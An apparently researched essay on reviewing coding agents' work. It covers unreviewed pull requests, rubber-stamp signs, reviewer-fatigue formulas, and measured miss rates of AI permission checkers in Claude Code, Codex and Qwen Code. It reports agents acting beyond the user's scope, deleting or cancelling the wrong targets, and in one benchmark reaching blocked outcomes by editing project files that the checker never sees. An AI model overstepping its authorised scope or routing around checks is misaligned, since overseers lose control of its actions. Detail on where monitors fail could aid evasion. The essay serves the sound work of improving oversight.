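In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 changes that coding agents had proposed to public projects on GitHub. About 61% got no review, and AI tools alone reviewed most of the rest. The counts imply that a person helped review only 16%.

But the gap in review between agents' and people's changes nearly disappears within the same projects. In the projects where Duma and colleagues could compare the two, 29% of agent-written changes got no review, against 35% of human-written ones. A person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the humans'. The low overall figure therefore probably reflects which projects agents work in more than how people treat agents' code. However, about 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared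 with under 2% of those on people's changes.

Review coverage has also changed quickly, so statistics from early 2025 are a poor guide to current practice. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agent-written changes without review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the human figure of about 14%. The median time to merge them rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours.

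*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) compares agents' and people's code changes in the same projects during that early period, excluding changes that were still open. Projects merged 9.6% of the agents' changes within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, against 2.9% of the humans'. Some of the developers who launched the agents may have read the code before proposing it. Differences between projects accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' changes took to resolve, so an average across GitHub is a poor guide to any particular team.

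Evidence is mixed on whether agents' code needs more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. He et al. found no such difference at their company.

### Human, AI-assisted and automated review

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), Zhong, Noei and colleagues studied 1.02 million reviewed changes in 207 projects that moved from human review to AI-assisted review and then to AI agents as reviewers. The time to a decision fell by 2.5 days per thousand lines in projects that adopted agents gradually and by 4.5 days per thousand lines in those that switched rapidly. It didn't change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on earlier AI reviewers.

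Zhong and colleagues conclude that the faster reviews were no better. They judged quality by "review smells", warning signs such as a change of more than 500 lines, a missing description, or one reviewer handling at least half of an author's changes. AI-involved reviews had more of these signs than purely human ones, mainly because the same reviewer handled so many of an author's changes. But a project that runs one AI tool on every change will trigger that warning automatically. The study therefore provides good evidence on speed but much less on how many faults reviewers caught.

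The reviews that an agent opened are more worrying. The agent typically posted a summary, and a person replied with one short comment. In one example, the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the change. A reviewer who relies on the agent's summary in this way approves the change without examining it much.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) offers the best comparison of the share of bugs that human and AI reviewers catch. It used 1,000 past changes containing known bugs, half of which human reviewers had caught before merging and half of which people found only later. The best AI reviewer identified 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, or 71.9% overall. A model from five months earlier identified 47.7% overall. Together,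 people and the best AI reviewer would have caught 82.1%.

People score 50% on this test only because the researchers chose equal numbers of caught and missed bugs, so the test doesn't establish that AI reviewers beat human ones. It also counts only bugs that someone eventually found. It doesn't measure false alarms, although the best reviewer made about six comments per change. On private code from one large company, scores fell by up to 25.5%. But the AI reviewer found nearly two-thirds of the known bugs that had got past people, which is a strong reason to use one alongside human review.

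Giving a person the AI's review to work from may not combine the strengths of both. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews redirected expert developers' attention. The experts found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. It might be safer for people to finish their own review before they see the AI's comments.

Developers can also infer too much when an AI reviewer makes no comments. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a tool that reviews every pull request at OpenAI. They deliberately let it miss some faults to reduce false alarms, because developers bypass tools that raise too many. When it comments, authors change their code about 53% of the time. OpenAI offers this reviewer to customers, but its staff warn against treating a clean review as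 a guarantee.

### Scoring the risk of a change

*The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes that agents check every merge and that people approve only high-risk, novel or legally regulated changes. This requires a way to estimate risk before anyone has reviewed the change. A useful score would approximate

expected damage = chance of a fault × chance that the automated review misses it × cost if it does

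Yang and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how the odds that an AI reviewer catches a bug vary with each property of the code change. The odds are the probability of catching the bug divided by the probability of missing it. They were 0.59 times as high for each standard-deviation increase in the change's size, measured on a logarithmic scale, and 0.52 times as high when the change was a bug fix rather than a new feature. They were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines.

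As a rough illustration, suppose reviewers have a 72% chance of catching a bug in a new feature (odds of 2.57). If the change were one standard deviation larger, the chance would fall to about 60% (odds of 1.52). If the larger change were a bug fix instead of a new feature, the chance would be about 44% (odds of 0.79). Large bug fixes therefore deserve closer human attention, even when they have a reassuring title such as "fix login error".

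McIntosh and colleagues found two useful predictors of how likely a component is to have defects. Components with many occasional contributors had more later defects in all four releases, and components with more earlier defects had more later ones in three. Both predicted defects more consistently than review coverage did. The harm a defect would do depends on what the code controls, so someone who knows the system has to estimate it.

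Risk scores can miss risky code because they are based on faults that people found. If nobody looks closely at a component, no faults are recorded and it gets a low score. A team should therefore also closely review some randomly chosen low-scoring changes.

### Signs of a rubber stamp and how to check them

Review times that don't rise with a change's complexity are one possible sign of rubber-stamping in code-review records. Others are approval within seconds, no comments on large changes, and one person approving most changes. Each can have an innocent explanation.

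A reviewer who approves a 500-line change after two minutes, a rate of 15,000 lines an hour, may be rubber-stamping it, or she may have read it the day before and be approving it again after a trivial update. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes such repeat approvals at a London start-up where agents do much of the programming. In less than three weeks, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals there because the proposed change had been updated, and 29 of those updates only brought in the latest version of the main program. One engineer described re-approving unchanged work as "close to zero effort". Comparing the approved version with the last one the same person reviewed shows how much of the code was new to her. If much of it was new and she still approved it within seconds, a colleague should review it.

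A reviewer who approves a large change without comment may have read none of it. But a tool may have generated most of the lines, the change may rename one item in hundreds of places, or she may have discussed it with the author in person. To find out, a manager can set aside the generated and repetitive lines and ask her soon after the review what the rest does and what she tested. If she examined the change, she should be able to name a risk she considered and explain how she ruled it out.

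Written comments no longer prove that a person examined the code, because an agent can write them. At Manji's company, an engineer approved eight related changes in ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. The engineer said that agents draft such reviews and a person checks their findings. Both engineers at the company said that review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the proposed code, such as real data or extreme values. Evidence that a reviewer did this is more convincing than a long comment. One of the engineers found a test that failed in three of five runs on their own computer, although the automated checks had passed.

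One person may approve most changes because colleagues know she never objects, or because she is the only one who understands that part of the program. Small teams have little choice but to rely on one reviewer. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026), which covers 25,264 agent-written changes, found that usually only one developer oversaw the agent's work. To tell an expert from a rubber stamp, a team can give another qualified reviewer a random sample of the changes she approved, mixed with changes approved by others, with the approvers' names removed. If the second reviewer finds many more serious faults in the first reviewer's changes, after allowing for size and difficulty, the first reviewer is probably approving too easily.

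The team should also confirm that the account's owner made the decisions. In the last two weeks of Manji's study, all 263 changes merged into the main program, apart from routine updates by a bot, had a valid approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted from the technical lead's account. Manji, who was the technical lead, had made some of these decisions himself and left others to agents, but kept no record of which. He recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from accounts that no agent can use.

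## Calculating whether reviewing everything catches the most

Whether reviewing every action stops the largest number of harmful actions depends on how much reviewers' catch rate falls as their load grows and how well a team can identify risky actions beforehand. A team that has measured both can compare reviewing all actions with reviewing any selection of them.

### The formula

Suppose an agent proposes N actions in a day. A rule or a model ranks them from most to least risky, and reviewers see only the top n. Let R(n) be the share of all harmful actions that are among those n, and let c(n) be the reviewers' average catch rate when they review n actions. Then

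share of harmful actions stopped = R(n) × c(n)

Under full review, every harmful action reaches a reviewer, so R(N) is 1 and the share stopped is c(N). Reviewing n actions therefore beats reviewing all of them exactly when

R(n) > c(N) ÷ c(n)

Suppose reviewers catch 40% of the harmful actions they see when they review everything, and 80% when they review only a selection. Reviewing the selection catches more harmful actions overall if it contains more than half of them. The break-even point is the same if the rates are 10% and 20%, because it depends only on their ratio. A team needs to know this ratio to choose between the two arrangements, and the rates themselves to judge whether either is good enough.

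The formula assumes that unreviewed actions go ahead. If an automated checker blocked some of them, selective review would stop a larger share.

### A worked example

In its trial, Anthropic found catch rates of about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. To illustrate, we can assume that a reviewer catches 17% of the harmful actions among her first 50 prompts and 5% of those among the rest, although attention doesn't really drop all at once.

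Suppose an agent sends her 100 prompts, and harmful actions are as likely to come late as early. If she reviews all 100, she stops 11% of the harmful actions, the average of 17% and 5%. If she reviews only 20, she stops 17% of the harmful actions among those 20. To match full review, the 20 must contain about 65% (11 ÷ 17) of all the harmful actions.

| Prompts reviewed | Share of harmful actions included | Catch rate | Share of harmful actions stopped |
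|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| 20, well ranked | 90% | 17% | 15.3% |
| 20, at break-even | 65% | 17% | 11% |
| 20, at random | 20% | 17% | 3.4% |

She would stop far fewer harmful actions if she cut prompts at random, so the advantage of selective review depends on the ranking. The catch rate in this example stays at 17% up to the fiftieth prompt, so she might as well review the top 50 instead of the top 20. If the top 50 contained 98% of the harmful actions, she would stop 16.7% of all harmful actions. In general, reviewing more actions stops more harmful ones as long as R(n) grows by a larger percentage than c(n) shrinks.

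The order of the prompts matters too. If the reviewer could see the riskiest actions first, full review would stop at least 15.8% with the same ranking, slightly more than reviewing only the selected 20, because the later reviews couldn't distract from the dangerous actions. But an agent asks for approval when it needs to act, so a harmful request may come after 80 routine ones. Someone who checks a day's log afterwards can sort it by risk and read as far as is useful.

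The example also assumes that the catch rate falls with the number of prompts rather than with the hours that pass. If time lowers it instead, 20 prompts spread over the same day would get the same average catch rate as 100. Break-even would then be 100%, and no selection could catch more than reviewing everything. Anthropic's two figures don't show which explanation is right, because prompts and time accumulate together. But a good selection also makes harmful actions more common among the prompts reviewed, which could raise the catch rate above 17%.

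### When attention barely declines

If the catch rate instead falls steadily from 17% at the first prompt to 15% at the hundredth, full review stops 16% of the harmful actions. A reviewer who sees only 20 prompts catches 16.8% of the harmful ones among them, so those 20 must include 95% of all harmful actions to match full review. The ranking that easily beat full review before, with 90% of the harmful actions in the top 20, now stops only 15.1%.

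Some real reviewers decline even less than that. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the screening mammograms of more than a million women in England, read by 360 experts. The share of cancers the experts detected didn't change as they read 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also got faster, from about 74 seconds per case to 55, and recalled fewer women for further tests, with the rate falling from 4.66% to 3.24%. With a flat catch rate, break-even is 100%, so skipping cases can only reduce the number of cancers caught.

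The experts chose their own session lengths, which could have hidden a decline if quicker or more careful readers worked longer. But recalls and reading time fell at every session length, and also when two experts read the same cases in opposite orders. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, in which detected cancers fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases. If that fall was steady and came from the readers rather than the mix of cases, a selection of 20 cases would have to contain about 98% of the cancers for reviewing it to catch as many as reviewing all 100.

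These readers are specialists who set their own pace and take breaks when they choose. A programmer who approves commands between other tasks may lose attention much faster, but the mammogram data are a good reason to measure this rather than assume it.

The closest test with agents' actions also favours full review, though only slightly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. For another group, a model selected only 10 actions to show them, including all seven overreaching ones, and this group blocked 53.9% of the seven.

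In the formula's terms, R(10) was 1, the best any ranking can achieve, yet the selection did no better. The group with fewer prompts also spent longer on each, about 12 seconds instead of 8. The difference between 59.6% and 53.9% is small enough to be due to chance, and 18 prompts in about 11 minutes are probably too few to tire anyone. The result suggests that below some load, removing prompts doesn't improve the catch rate.

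Another group in Yan's study wrote their own rules for four kinds of action, choosing between "allow", "ask" and "never". They mostly chose "ask". About 81% of the overreach reached them as prompts, and they refused only 33% of it, so their decisions stopped 27% of all overreach. Their "never" rules blocked another 13%, for a total of 40%, well below the share stopped under full review. The refusal rate may be low partly because the warier participants chose "never", which left the prompts to the others. Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment. Still, people who reviewed fewer prompts refused a smaller share of the overreach they saw, so a team can't assume that a catch rate measured under one arrangement will hold under another with a similar number of prompts.

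### Limited time instead of fatigue

Even a tireless reviewer catches less when she divides a fixed amount of time among more actions. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that once the work exceeds the time reviewers have, they skip some outputs or review each one less thoroughly.

To estimate how much a shallower review misses, Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from search theory, which Koopman published in 1946. If a problem is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

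1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the average time it takes to find a problem that is there. Suppose κ is two minutes and a reviewer has 100 minutes for 100 actions. With one minute each, she catches 39% of the harmful ones. With five minutes for each of the top 20, she catches 92% of those among them, so the selection needs to contain only 43% of all harmful actions to break even. At 90%, it would stop 83%, more than twice as many as full review.

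If she had 1,000 minutes instead, or if the organisation hired nine more people like her, full review would catch over 99% of harmful actions. Reviewing only a selection would then catch as many only if the selection contained nearly every harmful action. In this model, an organisation that can afford enough reviewers should have them review everything, as long as their attention really doesn't decline.

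Dividing the time equally isn't the best approach, though. Koopman later showed that a searcher should spend time only where the target is likely enough to be. In Lijo's version, checking is worthwhile only when

chance of a problem > κ ÷ (cost of missing it − cost of fixing it when found)

with everything in minutes. If κ is 5, a missed problem costs 600 minutes and fixing one costs 10, the threshold is about 0.85%. An item with a 5% chance of a problem deserves about nine minutes, and one with a 0.5% chance deserves none. If a miss would cost 6,000 minutes, the threshold falls to about 0.08%, and the second item is worth checking after all.

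Lijo wrote about people checking AI-written drafts but tested the model only on AI reviewers. Nobody has measured κ for people reading an agent's commands, and it probably varies widely between commands.

### Counting damage and false blocks

Measuring the share of harmful actions stopped gives a misplaced test file the same weight as a deleted customer database. A team can correct this by weighting each harmful action by its likely damage and replacing R(n) with the share of total damage in the top n. The catch rate needs the same weights, because reviewers may be better or worse at spotting the most damaging actions.

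Suppose 10 of the 100 actions are harmful. Nine would take an hour each to repair, and one would take 91 hours. If the 20 actions selected for review include the nine one-hour mistakes but not the 91-hour one, they cover 90% of the harmful actions but only 9% of the damage. At the catch rates from the first example, reviewing them prevents about 1.5% of the damage, compared with 11% under full review. A selection of 20 whose only harmful action is the 91-hour mistake prevents 15.5%. A ranking that finds most of the harmful actions can therefore still be the wrong one to use.

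False blocks add a cost on the other side, because a reviewer who sees more harmless actions has more chances to stop one. Including the time spent on reviews, the net benefit is

damage prevented − (number of false blocks × cost of each) − cost of reviewers' time

With the slow decline from 17% to 15%, full review catches more than the well-ranked selection of 20, but only slightly. If 2 of the 100 actions are harmful, it stops about 0.017 more harmful actions per 100, or roughly one more in every 5,700 actions. Reviewers handle 80 more prompts per 100 actions, which takes 40 minutes at 30 seconds each. If they wrongly block 5% of the harmless ones, they also make about four more false blocks, which take another eight minutes at two minutes each.

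Dividing the extra 48 minutes by 0.017 gives about 2,750 minutes, or 46 hours. Full review is worth the extra time only if the average harmful action does more than 46 hours' worth of damage. Lijo calls this kind of figure the break-even defect cost. A team can compare it with its own stakes without first agreeing on exactly how much damage every mistake does. Losing a branch that someone can restore does far less than 46 hours' worth of damage, while losing a live database could easily do more.

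In Yan's study, people who reviewed every action each blocked about 0.4 more overreaching actions than people who reviewed only those a model selected, but also about 0.3 more actions the task required. Which group did better depends on whether an unwanted purchase is worse than a missing airport ride. The false-block rate can also change with load. The mammogram readers recalled fewer healthy women as their sessions went on, so a team should measure false blocks at the same loads as catches.

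### Simulations of a reviewer who tires

Turan applied similar reasoning to the 125 coding actions described earlier, using a formula for a reviewer's reliability after ℓ requests:

reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (requests beyond capacity)

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. By the forty-fifth request she catches 60% of dangerous actions, and from the sixty-fifth onwards only 20%. Fixed rules scored the risk of clear cases, and a language model scored ambiguous ones. Turan then varied the risk score above which an action went to the reviewer.

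| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when sending everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For all three capacities, sending every action to the reviewer was less safe than sending 64% to 72% of them. As the share sent to her increases, safety rises at first because she sees more of the dangerous actions, then falls as she becomes too tired to recognise them. An attacker could exploit this by sending enough harmless requests to exhaust her, followed by a harmful one.

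The curve follows from the assumed fatigue, so it can't be evidence that people tire this way. When Turan left fatigue out and penalized letting a forbidden action through 50 times as heavily as a needless interruption, the policy with the lowest total penalty sent the reviewer almost everything. The scores and labels were the same in both calculations, so the argument for sending fewer actions depends on the fatigue formula.

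The exact percentages don't carry over to ordinary work either. Turan alone decided the correct label for each action, and the personas used to show how much reviewers might disagree were language models, not people. Of the 125 actions, 83 counted as dangerous, so even a perfect ranking would have had to send the reviewer about two-thirds of the actions to include every dangerous one. If 2% of actions are harmful, a good ranking could fit nearly all of them into a much smaller selection, and the best share to send could be far below 64%. Turan also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, which makes the share of dangerous actions let through too low for a real person. Correcting that assumption alone wouldn't move the peak, because reducing reliability by the same proportion at every point on the curve leaves the break-even point unchanged.

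The idea that a system should take a reviewer's fatigue into account comes from research on learning to defer, in which a model either decides a case itself or passes it to a person. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume that a person first warms up and then tires:

accuracy during warm-up = start + (peak − start) × (cases handled ÷ cases needed to reach the peak)²

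accuracy afterwards = floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(k × (cases handled − midpoint)))

Here k sets how sharply accuracy falls around the midpoint of the decline. In one example curve, the person's accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after a twentieth of the session, and has fallen halfway to a floor of 70% about three-eighths of the way through. Only cases the system sends to the person add to fatigue. The system learns by trial and error when to use the person's limited attention, so late in a session it may give the model a hard case that it would have given the person earlier.

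In image-classification tasks with simulated people, splitting the cases between a person and a model worked better than giving them all to either one when the person tired at a normal or rapid rate. Splitting the cases did not help when the person's accuracy stayed above 80% throughout. This matches the break-even formula, but the comparison favors selective review more than the formula does, because a model decides the cases the person never sees instead of letting them all through.

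Zhang and colleagues also used the decline from an older study of radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. If the rate fell steadily, a selection of 20 mammograms, with the other 80 left unchecked, would have to contain about 94% of the cancers to beat full review. So a reviewer can tire noticeably and still catch more by reviewing everything.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, replace the assumed curve with one that the system learns from the person's past results. They tested it partly by replaying the recorded answers of three people whose accuracy had dropped during image-labelling sessions. Taking the decline into account raised the combined accuracy of person and model by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement came from relying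 on people less when they were less accurate. Each person's accuracy depended on how far into the session they were, not on how many images the system sent them, so the study doesn't test whether fewer requests keep a reviewer fresh. Mou and colleagues also point out that a system that rarely consults someone can't detect when her accuracy recovers, and they suggest sending her an occasional case to check.

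### The missing fatigue curve

No study has yet fitted a fatigue curve to people reviewing real agents' actions. Turan calls for such a study, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing an AI's suggestions also apply to reviewing its actions. Without that curve, nobody can say where the peak of the inverted U lies for a given team, or whether it lies below full review.

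The closest evidence for agents' commands comes from the scalex.dev browser game. Players missed fewer threats after their first few decisions, then missed more towards the end, which resembles the warm-up and decline that Zhang and colleagues assume. But each game was short, and players were running out of time when the misses increased. Yu and colleagues found that approvals rose over a much longer period of real work, but nobody knows how many of those approvals were mistakes.

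Medicine offers a measured relationship between the number of alerts and people's response. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care that 112 clinicians received. With each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any given one. If that relationship is causal and holds at every level, the number they accept per visit is proportional to

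reminders per visit × 0.7^(reminders per visit)

This peaks at about 2.8 reminders. The median clinician received 3.2, so by this estimate, adding more would slightly reduce the total number accepted. That would be an inverted U in real work, but the study was observational, and accepting a reminder isn't the same as catching a harmful action. Acceptance depended on how many reminders arrived in one visit and how many were repeats, not on the clinicians' total number of patients and visits. Their response to newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months. For someone reviewing an agent's actions, fatigue may therefore depend more on the number of prompts per task than on the number per day.

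A company could measure the curve by randomly assigning sessions to different loads, say 20 or 100 approval requests, and running a seeded test with one planted action at a random point in each session. Keeping all sessions the same length would separate the effect of load from that of time. The company would need about 520 planted actions at each load to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 17% versus 11%. About 95 at each load would be enough for a fall from 60% to 40%.

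## Choosing which actions a person reviews

Selective review can stop more harm than full review only if the selection contains most of the harmful actions. A team can make that selection in four steps, each of which leaves less for the next one to handle:

1. Limit what the agent can reach.
2. Let it take reversible actions inside that limit without review.
3. Send everything else to fixed rules, an automated checker or a person.
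4. Decide whether people judge single actions or whole plans.

### Limits and reversible actions

An agent without the password to a live database can't delete it, even if its reviewer is careless. By default, OpenAI's Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has to ask before it uses the network or changes anything outside that folder.

Limits that are too tight bring back the stream of routine prompts, which users then switch off. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the guide to Codex's automated checker, recommends adjusting the limits first when too many mundane actions need review. A team can allow access to a scratch folder the agent often uses, or add a rule that permits one exact command, such as the one that runs a project's tests. This takes upkeep, because each new task may require another change to the sandbox.

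Inside the limits, the agent can take reversible actions without human review. When its automated checker is on, Claude Code edits project files freely, since version control keeps the earlier versions. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. The model classified 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person who reviewed only irreversible actions would see about 8 requests per 1,000 actions. But the model classified each action in isolation, and some may have been simulations, so a team should measure the share among its own agents' actions.

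An undo also helps only if someone uses it in time. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a system that lets an agent run each command, then shows the agent a summary of the changes and relies on it to reverse the harmful ones. In 102 tasks, the agent had to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. The agent reversed changes in 66 of the runs, and 35% of all runs still ended in harm. On a second set of tasks, some of which involved leaked passwords, the system did no better than no approval, because nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it.

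People still have to decide what an agent should do inside its sandbox. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than expected without leaving their assigned workspace.

### When asking a person is worthwhile

Fixed rules suit actions whose acceptability doesn't depend on the task. For example, Claude Code's checker is never supposed to approve sending code or passwords to an outsider, so a user who wants to do that must switch modes or run the command themselves. When acceptability does depend on the task, research on learning to defer suggests that the machine should ask a person if the expected harm from its own error exceeds the burden of asking.

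Suppose a harmful action takes 600 minutes to repair, wrongly blocking a harmless action wastes 5 minutes, and asking a person takes 1 minute. If an action has a 2% chance of being harmful, letting it run wastes 12 minutes on average and blocking it wastes 4.9. Asking someone who always answers correctly takes 1 minute, so the machine should ask. If the chance of harm is 0.1%, letting the action run is best because it wastes 0.6 minutes on average. If the chance is 90%, blocking is best because it wastes 0.5 minutes on average. With these figures, asking is the best choice when the chance of harm is between about 0.17% and 80%.

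Real reviewers make mistakes, so the full cost of asking is

interruption + (chance of harm × miss rate × cost of a miss) + (chance of no harm × false-block rate × cost of a false block)

If the reviewer wrongly blocks 2% of harmless actions, the range in which asking is worthwhile shrinks quickly as her catch rate falls.

| Reviewer's catch rate | Ask when the chance of harm is |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20% to 6.0% |
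| 50% | 0.37% to 1.3% |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's trial | never |

Above each range, the machine should block the action without asking, because a reviewer who misses a lot will probably approve it. This result depends on false blocks wasting little time, as they do when the agent quickly finds another way to do the job. If a false block wasted an hour, asking even the weakest reviewer in the table would be worthwhile between about 2.7% and 10%. The rule therefore requires a measured catch rate, as does the break-even condition for full review.

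Choosing which actions a person reviews also requires a machine that can estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Yan built a classifier that sorted tools by their consequences, such as deleting something or spending money, and then simulated users who had banned a whole category. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in the banned categories. When it referred its low-confidence answers to the user, 11% could still pass without review, and needless prompts rose from 4% to 7%. Only 3 of 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold, so most errors did not prompt a question.

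Repeating the classification might reveal some of those errors. When Yan ran the classifier ten times on each of ten difficult tools, five of the tools received different action labels across runs. Ten clear tools received the same labels every time.

### Ten thousand actions at OpenAI

In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues, the sandbox handled 9,280 without review. The other 720 had to cross the sandbox's boundary, and an automated checker approved 713 of them and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 requests instead of 3.

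A second AI agent, rather than a person, reviewed all 720 requests. It reads the conversation, the relevant commands and their results, and can look up missing facts without changing anything. OpenAI calls the arrangement "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox and its limits stay the same. Whether the swap makes people safer depends on how carefully they reviewed requests before.

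The sample doesn't show how many harmful actions got through. If all seven denials were correct, the checker probably missed about one harmful action if it catches 90% of them, or about 63 if it catches 10%. The published numbers would be the same in either case. To estimate the catch rate, OpenAI tested the checker on artificial cases. The checker denied 90.3% of those in which an agent went too far while trying to help, and 99.3% of those in which hidden instructions led the agent to run hostile code or send data out. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the checker can't be relied on against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions.

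### How Claude Code's checker decides

Claude Code skips its checker for actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, for actions that match a user's narrow rules, and for edits to files inside the project. Everything else goes to the checker, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The checker is a language model that decides in two stages. In the first, it gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it considers the same evidence again and reasons through the case before it decides. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

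| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the quick stage alone would stop 850, and the two stages together would stop 40. The second stage clears about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through about 11% of the real overreach that the quick stage caught. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

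In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the dangerous operation but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the checker treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. This stops the agent from persuading the checker to approve a command, and keeps out hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file. But if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the checker can't see where that ID came from or whose job it is.

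When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the decision returns to the user. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that new terminal sessions on every plan now start with the checker, so the checker is the usual reviewer for many users.

### Ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target

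Automated checkers do much worse when a command looks routine and only its target is wrong. In April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues) tested Claude Code's checker with AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches. Each request had a clear purpose but left its exact target, reach or risk unclear.

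The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 81% of those that went too far got through. Of the 160 that reached the checker, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The other 36.8% of the 253 never reached the checker because the agent made those changes by editing project files. For example, if the usual command for deleting old build files wasn't available, the agent edited the file that recorded them. A rule that lets all project edits run is therefore safe only if none of those files controls something more important.

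In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave the same 128 requests to newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). The products' checkers approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code (54%), 28 of 35 in Qwen Code (80%) and 78 of 84 in Codex (93%). They also blocked 37% of the authorised actions in Claude Code, 31% in Qwen Code and 10% in Codex. No product's checker was significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than an authorised one.

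Using a stronger model didn't solve the problem. When Codex's checker judged the 84 actions again, it missed 77, and it missed 82 when it used a stronger model from the same company. In Claude Code, a stronger model cut the misses from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because it refused to answer in the second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. The stronger model also raised the number of false blocks from 23 to 134 in a separate set of 224 authorised actions.

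### What one sentence of scope changed

The checkers approved so many of these actions mainly because nobody had told them the limits. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of work tickets. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include this limit. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that weren't in the request or in anything the agent had read.

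Yang and colleagues then added one statement of scope to each request. For the file task, it limited deletion to files in the development environment that belonged to a named user and a named part of the project. The checkers judged the same recorded actions again, with these results:

| Checker | Misses before | Misses after | False blocks before | False blocks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
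| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The "before" figures differ from the original results because the checkers don't always give the same answer twice. Across three rounds, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.

The statement also changed what the agents tried to do. With the original requests, 91 of 384 tasks ended with a change outside the permitted scope, and the checkers missed most of these mistakes. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated in one sentence at the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions.

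Yang and colleagues tested ten model settings using the same procedure and found that showing the models the results of earlier commands helped only when the limits were also stated. The overall miss rate stayed at about 60% without stated limits, but fell from 9% to 2% with them. The difference was largest for job cancellations, where the command identifies a job only by its number. Even with the limits stated, the models missed 60% of the wrong cancellations when they couldn't see whose jobs the numbers belonged to, compared with 4% when they could. To guard against hostile text, Claude Code's checker doesn't read the results of earlier commands, which makes this kind of mistake harder to catch.

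A stated limit also has to be binding. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 medium-risk actions as having little authorisation but approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

These results are probably the best a scope statement can achieve, because Yang and colleagues wrote the statements from the answer key and included every relevant limit, while a real user may forget one. They cite another experiment in which agents still chose wrong targets in 40–49% of the runs that changed something when only the environment was clarified.

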